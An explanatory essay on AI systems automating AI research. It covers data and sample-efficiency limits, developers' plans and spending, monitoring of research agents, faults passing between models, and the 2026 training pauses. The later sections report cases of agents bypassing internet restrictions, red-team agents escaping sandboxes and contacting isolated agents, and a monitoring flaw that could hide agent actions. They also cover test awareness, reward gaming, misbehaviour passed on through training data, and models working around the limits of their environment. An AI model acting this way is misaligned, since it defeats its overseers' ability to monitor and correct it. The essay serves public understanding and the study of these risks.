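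*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would use early results to predict where self-improvement levels off. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating data's contribution to software progress. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) calls data less understood than AI's other two inputs, compute and algorithms, and lists data's contribution to production as an open problem.

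### How fast is sample efficiency improving?

Both obstacles would matter less if AI could learn from far fewer examples. Some researchers have recently reported large savings in data, mostly with small models. Kim and colleagues found their fivefold saving using a dataset of 200 million tokens. *q0* (2026) used 100 million tokens and matched the benchmark accuracy of an ordinary training run on about 16 times as much text. The method it was compared with had already achieved a factor of 12, and the two differed by less than two percentage points in accuracy.

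*IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model that trained on 72 billion tokens and scored 0.574 on average. A similar-sized model trained on 56 times as much text scored 0.586. But the second model had seen more than 10,000 tokens per weight, and additional text adds little at that point, so the comparison exaggerates how much better the new method learns.

The gains look more modest in larger training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested an addition to the network's design in a model with 8 billion weights, trained on one trillion tokens. The model needed about 30 per cent fewer tokens to match an ordinary model's final score on a widely used knowledge test, a 1.4-fold improvement. The paper also cites a finding that the saving from a newer family of training algorithms fell to at most 9 per cent in a model with 1.2 billion weights.

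Even the lower estimate puts the gap in sample efficiency between models and people at a factor of 100,000, which seven fivefold improvements combined would not quite close. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language-model training has become. The gap may be narrower when a trained model learns one new subject. *A Stargate for Data* estimates that a model might need the equivalent of hundreds of textbooks where a person needs one.

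### Do learning algorithms transfer between fields?

An AI system that had become superhuman at AI research might never have practised most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this with an extra term in their condition for broad capability. In the example with a total of 1.12, suppose that, because other fields lack data, each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capability to efficiency by 0.2 per cent. The total for broad capability is then 0.92. Algorithmic efficiency would keep accelerating while broad capability grew more and more slowly.

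Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer between fields even when trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to master either game. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved to hunt on the savannah, yet they can learn string theory. AI could therefore develop an efficient learning algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and then use it to learn ordinary jobs.

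These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but they don't necessarily show that it will need little data there. AlphaZero had to play a new set of matches for each game it learned, and it needed each game's exact rules. Transformers also need a lot of images to learn about images. Of Forethought's examples, only the human brain clearly learns many different things from limited experience.

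In-context learning comes closest among current methods. A model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Forethought says this is already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch and expects it to improve greatly. It thinks that improvement will require models that can build new internal representations as they work, not just a longer list of words.

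In *The Goodhart Singularity*, published before Forethought's essay, Reed (2026) argues that researchers can't judge a learning algorithm without real and varied problems to test it on. Success on a company's own tests may not carry over to actual work. For example, according to Reed, the people who maintain the software in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

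Forethought and Reed draw opposite lessons from evolution. Forethought argues that evolution was never aimed at preparing people for mathematics, whereas AI companies can measure how well training transfers to new tasks and deliberately improve it. Reed stresses that evolution drew on a diverse set of real problems. Forethought does assume AI companies would have some real tasks for testing, so the remaining dispute is partly about how many they would need.

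A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than Waymo's cars needed, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. But the teenager has already spent many years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. In a case study described in Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took decades to develop, partly because safety limited how quickly developers could test and improve them.

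### Recording ordinary jobs

Forethought thinks that if AI learned as efficiently as people, the data for most jobs could be quick to gather. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would produce about 333 years of experience.

A collection that large would include many rare events. An event that happens to a worker once in 30 years would appear about 11 times. But each recording would last at most four months, so few would include both a major decision and its result.

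Some narrow tasks need much less data. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that performance on many tasks came close to its estimated maximum, or otherwise levelled off, within 5,000 examples. But a whole job combines many such tasks with decisions about which to do and when.

Reed argues that for most work the relevant data doesn't exist. The internet contains descriptions and advice, but few records of people doing the work, as if AlphaZero had to learn from chess commentary without seeing any games. Better sample efficiency can't make up for data that doesn't exist. Recording workers would fill part of this gap, but some information, such as how customers will respond to a new product, appears only when somebody tries to sell it.

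Reed told Transformer that recording every employee at the chipmaker TSMC would take months, and that he would expect the first attempt to fail. McIntyre says such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. His objection would be much weaker if AI could learn from messy experience as people do, and Forethought expects that it will by this stage.

Companies may also refuse to share their data with an AI developer that could help their competitors. Forethought suggests that the developer could pay them more than their expected future profits, or train an AI system that only they can use. But it explains how a deal could fail even if everyone stood to gain. Suppose three companies supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company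 keeps $4 of it because its data is scarce. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. Even if all three agree to sell, at least one will receive $3 or less and could earn $4 by refusing.

Forethought still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the acceleration. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model which suggests that the last part could take much longer. In the model, each task produces data that helps to automate it and sometimes related tasks. Automation can be fast at first, especially in a core of industries that produce useful data for one another. But if the stock of machines doesn't grow, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls only as a power of time. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, reaching 1 per cent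 would take ten times as long as reaching 10 per cent. People would keep some tasks that AI could do, because human labour would be cheaper for those tasks.

An earlier economics paper, *A Growth Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019), also found a natural limit. In its model, companies use data to reduce uncertainty, and the returns to data diminish in the long run. Farboodi, Koh and Xia argue that training data is different because it doesn't wear out and companies can copy the resulting AI system many times. When they let the economy keep adding machines, their model produces explosive growth despite diminishing returns to data.

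The economists' model treats data as a by-product of ordinary work and keeps the returns to data fixed. In Forethought's scenario, companies could pay for recordings of a job before automating it, and a better learning algorithm would learn more from each recording. The slow finish in the economists' model is therefore most relevant if AI continues to learn much less efficiently than people.

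## Are AI developers betting on time?

How soon AI can learn without human examples matters a great deal to companies that have already ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. The runaway argument begins with the claim that these companies are betting on time, which could mean either of two bets. In an automation bet, a developer bets that models will take over producing data and doing research before data, money or power runs short. In a safety bet, it bets that methods for controlling AI will mature before the systems become too capable to manage.

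A delay affects the two bets in opposite ways. Every month without automated research costs money if a developer is relying on it, but also gives safety researchers more time to work.

### What developers say they plan

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have a model by March 2028 that can advance research on deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and says it is "making strong progress" towards it.

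Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a projection rather than a target. If the trend continued, AI would by 2027 handle tasks that take people weeks, and it might eventually develop its successors without human involvement, according to a Ukrainian summary, LB.ua's *Anthropic закликав скоординовано сповільнити розвиток ШІ через ризики його самовдосконалення* (2026).

Anthropic went further in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. That is one blogger's reading of a very long document. In an amended version filed on 2 November, the *S-1/A-1*, Anthropic states that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself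 without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

Both companies openly plan to automate much of AI research. But in these statements, neither company says that present methods are bound to fail without better models. People who describe the strategy as waiting for better models to rescue them are inferring a motive. A company could have the same plan simply because automated research would be faster and cheaper.

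### What Anthropic tells investors about self-improvement

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO prospectus, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic warns that using AI to speed up its research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety measures. The company also warns that models that help build other models could pass on their flaws, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

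凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates two further admissions from the November amendment into Chinese. Anthropic had previously been slow to notice that its research had sped up considerably, and this could happen again. It might also soon reach the threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic based that expectation on internal measurements and on its next generation of models. It judged that no existing model had crossed the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. METR published its own assessment three days later.

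Investors have some reason to discount all this. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. This gives them some protection if shareholders later sue. The cover also states that no regulator has passed judgement on the prospectus's accuracy. And a prospectus is partly an advertisement, so a claim to be close to self-improving AI may attract buyers.

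That last suspicion applies to the forecast about the threshold, but much less to Anthropic's admission that it overlooked an acceleration in its own laboratories, since the admission makes the company look careless. The admission also counts against the safety bet, because a developer that learns of a speed-up only afterwards can't slow down at the right moment.

Anthropic's outside shareholders will have little say in the matter. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh its investors' returns against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

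### The spending is mainly a bet on customers

By 10 November, Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and that much of the rest extends through 2045. Another $150 billion to $175 billion may follow under arrangements without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

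Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, partly because it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than its commitments for the next year. But it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, based on figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It expected to raise another $84.6 billion through the share sale and a private placement. These funds together would cover the next year's commitments about three times over, so Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon.

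Anthropic's commitments after September 2027 come to about $830 billion. Spread evenly over 18 years, they would cost $46 billion a year, well below its present revenue. If they all fell due within nine years, they would cost $92 billion a year, about a third more than its present revenue, and Anthropic also has other expenses. In one recent quarter, its revenue grew from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. To meet its commitments, Anthropic needs customers to keep buying more AI for years, but it doesn't strictly need Claude to build its successor.

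Falling prices make this bet riskier than it looks from the totals. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Morningstar, a financial research company, found that the cost of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance had fallen from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Customers would have to buy 34 times as much for revenue to stay the same.

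Developers avoid the worst of this by selling newer models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter came from models less than six months old. Freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so a developer that released nothing for a year would be selling a model when comparable ones were free. Developers therefore have a strong reason to hurry, whatever they believe about self-improvement.

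The rewards for staying ahead are also large. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers did about $40 trillion worth of work in 2025. According to Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 to keep up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ten days after its chief executive called for a slower pace.

Anthropic said that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August, reports Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This internal use of its computers doesn't by itself show that Anthropic is making the automation bet, because a company that only wanted to release its next product before OpenAI did would use agents in the same way. If thezvi has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic itself treats automated research as a means of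 beating its rivals. In that case, we can't tell from what it buys whether it is betting on automation or trying to release products first.

Money can't remove every constraint. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, which may ease a shortage of electricity, though Reuters could not verify the report. Chips are harder to replace because most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced ones is in Taiwan. Anthropic says that efforts to build factories elsewhere may not reduce dependence on Taiwan much in the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The company also warns investors that any given training run may fail.

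### Can AI do the safety research in time?

OpenAI's planned AI researcher is supposed to work on alignment as well as deep learning, so the same system would help build more capable AI and help control it. Using AI for alignment is attractive because if models improve twice as fast, people have half as long to study each new level of capability and will need help to keep up.

Faster safety research isn't enough if everything else speeds up equally. Ghaffary reports that between 6 and 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources, depending on the kind of research, went to safety monitoring. Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic estimated safety work at roughly 6 per cent of its AI research computing for a sample week in July. Suppose safety receives 6 units of research effort and other work receives 94. If AI triples both,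 they rise to 18 and 282, but the ratio stays the same.

Tripling safety research would still help if the amount of safety work needed stayed fixed. If each more capable model brings new safety problems, AI has to speed up safety research more than other research, or the company has to give safety a larger share of its effort. But computing power is only a rough measure of effort, since some safety work needs many careful people and little computing power.

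AI may well help safety research less than other AI research. A program can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but it can't establish that a model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes models' possible awareness of its tests as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An AI system doing safety research and rewarded for good test results might therefore find a way to pass the test without making the model safer. The help could also come too late if models learn to judge safety research only after they have learned to speed up everything else.

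Trusting a model to check its successor is a separate difficulty. If one model's flaws can pass to the next, the first may overlook the flaws they share, even without intending to deceive anyone.

The best reply is that people don't have to take the AI's word for its results, because much safety research is engineering they can check, such as building monitoring software or searching for requests that make a model misbehave. If an AI system finds such a request, anyone can try it. People could also use models that are capable enough to help but not yet capable enough to be dangerous. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has said he is optimistic about aligning AI up to human-level intelligence but worried about what happens beyond it. He made these remarks to the Guardian, and Antena 3 reported them in Romanian in *Anthropic avertizează că ne apropiem rapid de un moment critic pentru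 omenire*.

This reply is much stronger for finding faults than for showing that none exist. If an AI system finds no fault, that is reassuring only if the system was able and willing to find one.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do the work without close direction. Anthropic reported in June that Claude-based agents had for the first time carried out a scientific study from start to finish, without people designing the experiments. But finishing a study is a low standard. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also finished their two papers, and the researchers who knew the subject rejected both.

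### Buying more time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow other AI development to gain time for safety work. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he asked for a slowdown that would provide an extra year or two. He wrote that progress would still seem fast and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

How much time a slowdown gains depends on how early it starts. Halving the pace gains two years if a dangerous capability is two years away at the present pace, but only six months if it is six months away. In the second case, developers would have to cut the pace to a third to gain a year, and to a fifth to gain two.

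Amodei's own estimate is close to the difficult end of that range. Boston 25 News reports that he said in September that an AI system might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet in six months to a year. Halving the pace at Anthropic would roughly undo the speed-up that METR found, returning the company to its pace of a year earlier.

Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June the company asked AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. thezvi finds the same position in the prospectus, in which Anthropic says it will admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also warns investors that its safety measures could slow it down "relative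 to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". A chief executive can sincerely want more time even if taking it would lose the company customers.

### How much time is there?

Forecasts of fast progress usually extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. In its June essay, Anthropic put that length at about 12 hours and said it was doubling every four months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), from the AI Futures Project, used a similar doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

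If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, starting from 12 hours in June 2026, it would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in autumn 2027 and half a year's work (about 1,000 hours) in summer 2028. A paper by 22 researchers comes to a similar result, with some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, as Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026).

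These dates depend heavily on the doubling time. If it were eight months instead of four, AI would not reach half a year's work until autumn 2030. The trend is also based largely on tasks with a clear pass or fail, while Naam found much slower growth in data from real work at OpenAI.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a record of accurate predictions ("superforecasters"), reports much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80 per cent, so their answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

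| Source | What AI would be able to do | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tasks that take people weeks | 2027 | Projection, if the trend continues |
| OpenAI | Research on deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | Company target |
| The 22 researchers | Research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Median forecast, if it happens before 2100 |

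The rows describe very different achievements. An AI system that could complete a six-month research project in 2028 might still be worse than a good lawyer or head teacher for many years, so the fast and slow forecasts could both be right. The earlier dates matter more for the safety bet, because a system doesn't have to master every profession to speed up AI research.

The institute's panel also answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute has suggested that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast forward by five months, a small change compared with the two-decade gap between the forecasts. Much of that gap exists because the forecasts are based on different definitions of success, so better measurements of the current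 pace won't close it.

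## What is the danger, and could the process be stopped?

The worry is that faster progress, though harmless in itself, would leave people further behind with every new model, because they would still need as long as before to test it, check its work and make rules about it. Tom Davidson of Forethought, interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks developers most need to "go slowly and cautiously" when the most extreme risks are emerging, but automated research would make progress fastest in that period.

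*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how decades of research could be compressed into years or months. This could bring longer lives and much greater wealth, but governments would have to deal with decades' worth of new technologies almost at once.

The argument that speed leads to catastrophe usually has five steps:

1. Models gain abilities faster than anyone can test for them.
2. People approve the work of AI systems without being able to check it.
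3. Faults in one model pass to the models it helps to train.
4. Competition discourages companies from slowing down to investigate.
5. A faulty model, or somebody misusing a model, does damage that nobody can undo.

Testing has already fallen behind at times, and people clearly can't check most of what agents do. The companies say they are under pressure to compete. Small experiments have shown faults passing from one model to another, but irreversible damage is still a forecast.

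### Tests that fall behind

Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If models improve twice as fast as before, a six-month gap between reports covers a year of progress at the old rate. If a year's progress took only four weeks, even a three-month gap would cover more than three years of progress.

Outside reviews take time too. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 came out almost four months later, on 5 November. By then, judging by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. A late review can still show whether the company's judgement was sound.

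Tests also stop being useful when every new model gets nearly full marks. By February 2026 this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models work on their own. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company instead based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Such a survey is a poor substitute for a test. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report after the review, so outside scrutiny had some effect.

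### Work that people can't check

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* summarises figures Anthropic has published on how it monitors its research and engineering agents. The company analysed more than 1 billion decisions that the agents made in August. One monitoring system screens every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. Another system checks the records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week reach a human reviewer, or one for every 4.5 million decisions.

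These figures don't show whether much of the unchecked work is bad. Few cases would reach the reviewers if the agents nearly always behaved well, or if the monitors missed a lot. To find out which is happening, a company could have people read a random sample of the records that the monitors passed. If they read 3,000 and found no serious fault, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one record in 1,000 had a serious fault. With so many records, that could still leave a large number of faults.

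Monitors can also have gaps. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This doesn't show that any agent did so.

Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, fears that engineers will become "rubber stamps" because they can't check agents' work in time. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, he says a better measure of human oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. Engineers who take a week have time to act if agents finish a new training run every month, but a week is far too long if an agent can use a faulty result in a hundred further experiments within a day.

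### Faults that pass from model to model

A model can influence its successor by writing training text, grading answers or writing the training software. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested the influence of training text in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training, although the lists never mentioned animals. A model that the researchers had trained to misbehave could pass on some of its bad behaviour in the same way.

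Filtering the text for harmful content would not have helped, because the numbers looked harmless. But the effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different pretrained models, so it may matter most when a company builds several versions from the same one. Nobody has shown that a leading company's model passed a dangerous fault to its successor in this way.

A system could also lose its safety training while improving itself. Suppose a model is given a task ten times and refuses twice because the task looks unsafe. If the reward counts only completed tasks, the two refusals get no reward, and training makes refusals less likely, even if the developer didn't intend this.

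*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that agents could become less safe as they built up memories of past tasks, even when they ran on leading models. Those agents changed through what they remembered, so the result doesn't show how much of a model's safety training would survive if the model were repeatedly trained on its own output.

Most experiments with such training measure accuracy. In the 15-round run by Wang and colleagues, accuracy peaked early and later declined. They tracked four common warning signs, including how varied the rewards and the model's answers were. All four fluctuated throughout and gave no warning of the decline, but the researchers' own measure did. They found the same pattern with five other methods. A gradual loss of caution might go unnoticed in the same way, especially since caution is harder to score than a maths answer. This is only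 an analogy, because the experiment didn't test safety.

Some undesirable behaviour may also come from abilities that developers want. OpenAI describes a model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of their environment, but this one often looked for a way around them. In an evaluation on NanoGPT, the model also found a significantly better way to lower the learning rate during training. A good researcher needs to keep trying after a failure, so developers can't simply train all persistence away.

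### From a faulty model to a disaster

AI companies are under strong competitive pressure to keep going. Anthropic says it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and Daniel O'Connell of the AI testing company EquiStamp told Cybernews that the big developers are gambling that they can stay in control. But competition doesn't always prevent a pause. OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

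To cause a disaster, a faulty model would also need access to something important, enough ability to do serious damage, and enough time before anyone responded. In Cao's worst case, an agent leaks a powerful model's weights, and anyone can then download and run the model. The damage would depend on what people did with it.

Companies already have many less serious cases to study. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. As far as anyone knows, most caused no harm outside the companies. The large number of incidents is good evidence that control is imperfect, but the incidents don't help much in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

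Some experts think that chance is already substantial. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, so his change of mind is more informative than a warning from someone who was always pessimistic. It is still a personal judgement, and there is no record of past catastrophes to test it against.

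### The paper by 22 researchers

Twenty-two researchers published a paper on 28 September 2026 about what might happen if AI took over AI research. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Dawn Song of Meta.

They start from the growing share of research and engineering that AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the paper, they think that within two years AI could do most complex research projects that now take people months. Once models reach expert level, a developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year of advances then takes only weeks.

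Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check on that scenario. Suppose a company's research labour grows a thousandfold while its compute for experiments stays the same. In the formula, the speed of progress in methods is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55. Since 1,000^0.55 is about 45, a year's progress in methods would take about eight days. But the formula describes today's companies, with thousands of researchers, and nobody knows whether it would hold for millions. Many of the new researchers would probably spend their time waiting for chips. A large training run also takes weeks or months, so the company couldn't train a new large model every eight days to use the latest methods.

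Olson reports that the 22 researchers consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, because limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. They argue for preparing anyway because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. They think that, in the most extreme case, losing control of AI systems could lead to human extinction.

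They propose several measures:

- Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, and report incidents.
- Regulators would station inspectors inside the companies, and independent evaluators would test the models.
- If a company failed to meet safety standards, there would be a way to scale back or pause some of its AI work.
- Governments would prepare for sudden job losses and for conflict between countries.

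METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on evidence that the public can't see. Resident inspectors would address this weakness because they could act on confidential evidence without publishing it. A regulator would need to pay these inspectors well and rotate them, because people who spend years inside a company can start to adopt its views.

Inspectors would also need help from AI. 정 reports that Song told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents because human ability alone isn't enough.

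Several of the authors help run companies that the rules would cover, so they know the problem unusually well. They also have an interest in the rules, since a large company can afford inspectors and reports more easily than a new competitor can. But the proposals would burden their own companies too, especially the power to pause the companies' work.

### Why some people think the danger is overstated

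The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call to slow down, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Huang has an interest in faster development because Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would affect. That doesn't make him wrong, but other sceptics give better reasons for doubt than the fact that he disagrees.

The most direct objection is that the acceleration may fade. Naam thinks the research loop is far too weak to sustain itself, and Bentley thinks real-world testing will slow it. If they are right, testers and governments will have more time than in the worst scenarios.

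Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate what an AI system can do from the power people give it. Hospitals, banks and governments adopt new technology slowly, particularly when mistakes would be serious, and they can keep people in charge of important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put more effort into making society resilient to accidents and misuse than into preventing powerful AI from being built.

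Their objection is convincing for a system that gives medical advice or manages a power station, because somebody has to install it first. It is less convincing for damage done through software. In this year's incidents, agents reached computers outside their test environments without anyone deciding to adopt the agents.

Sceptics can also point out that developers found and contained those incidents, then improved their defences. This is encouraging if future failures are also small enough to learn from, but Christiano and the 22 researchers worry that one could be too large for that.

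Faster research might produce better medicines, so a pause could also harm people who die waiting for them. That harm has to be weighed against how much safety the pause adds. An eleven-day pause to repair a known weakness is therefore much easier to justify than an indefinite one.

### What it takes to stop a training run

Training a large model requires thousands of chips, electricity, staff to keep everything running and someone to pay for it. The company in charge can end a training run by stopping the program. Developers save copies of the model's weights during training, so they can usually resume from the last copy and lose only the work done since then.

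Chips cost money even when idle. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, or about $110 million a day, so leaving all of it unused for eleven days would waste about $1.2 billion. A real pause would normally cost much less because the company could use the chips to serve customers or run safety tests. A company with more than $100 billion in cash could bear the direct cost, but losing customers to a rival that didn't pause could cost far more.

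### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. The table shows how limited these pauses were.

| Company | What led to it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face incident in July and rapid progress in its own research | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
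| Anthropic, summer | Incidents during its own evaluations | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and much other use of its most capable models | 11 days |

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the summer pause was meant to give the company time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI continued with smaller training runs to study how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date when OpenAI restarted the largest run.

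Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The measures applied to particular kinds of training and testing, so Anthropic could keep developing models in other ways.

OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Inference means running a trained model, so OpenAI also stopped using these models for work that required tools.

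Before restarting training, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

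One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version.

OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, blocked internet access and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had also fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood had found in their earlier review, but neither had verified the repairs.

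These pauses show that a company can stop important work at short notice, even when competition is intense. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to continue. The September pause had a clear purpose and a fairly clear end, because engineers could repair the weaknesses they found. It would be much harder to know when to end a pause over a model's hidden motives, because developers have no conclusive test for them.

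The two OpenAI pauses with a stated length add up to 25 days. Amodei's proposed slowdown would provide an extra year or two, at least 14 times as long.

### Who would decide?

At present, it would be up to the AI companies to stop the process. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems that it can't safeguard well enough. It also says nobody can assume that safety research will keep up. OpenAI decides for itself whether a risk is unacceptable.

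Anthropic has set a more specific warning line, which Rodriguez says it will reach when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Reaching the line requires these protections, but doesn't automatically stop training.

Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this line. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the line already. Both can be true, because a warning line is supposed to come before the danger. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, said that Anthropic seems to have crossed it, based on her reading of the later assessment and the company's policy.

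The line is hard to use because nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell whether it is above 2. If Anthropic waits until it is certain, it will probably act too late. If it acts as soon as 2 is plausible, it may act too early and lose some time. A policy meant to give early warning should accept acting too early more readily than acting too late.

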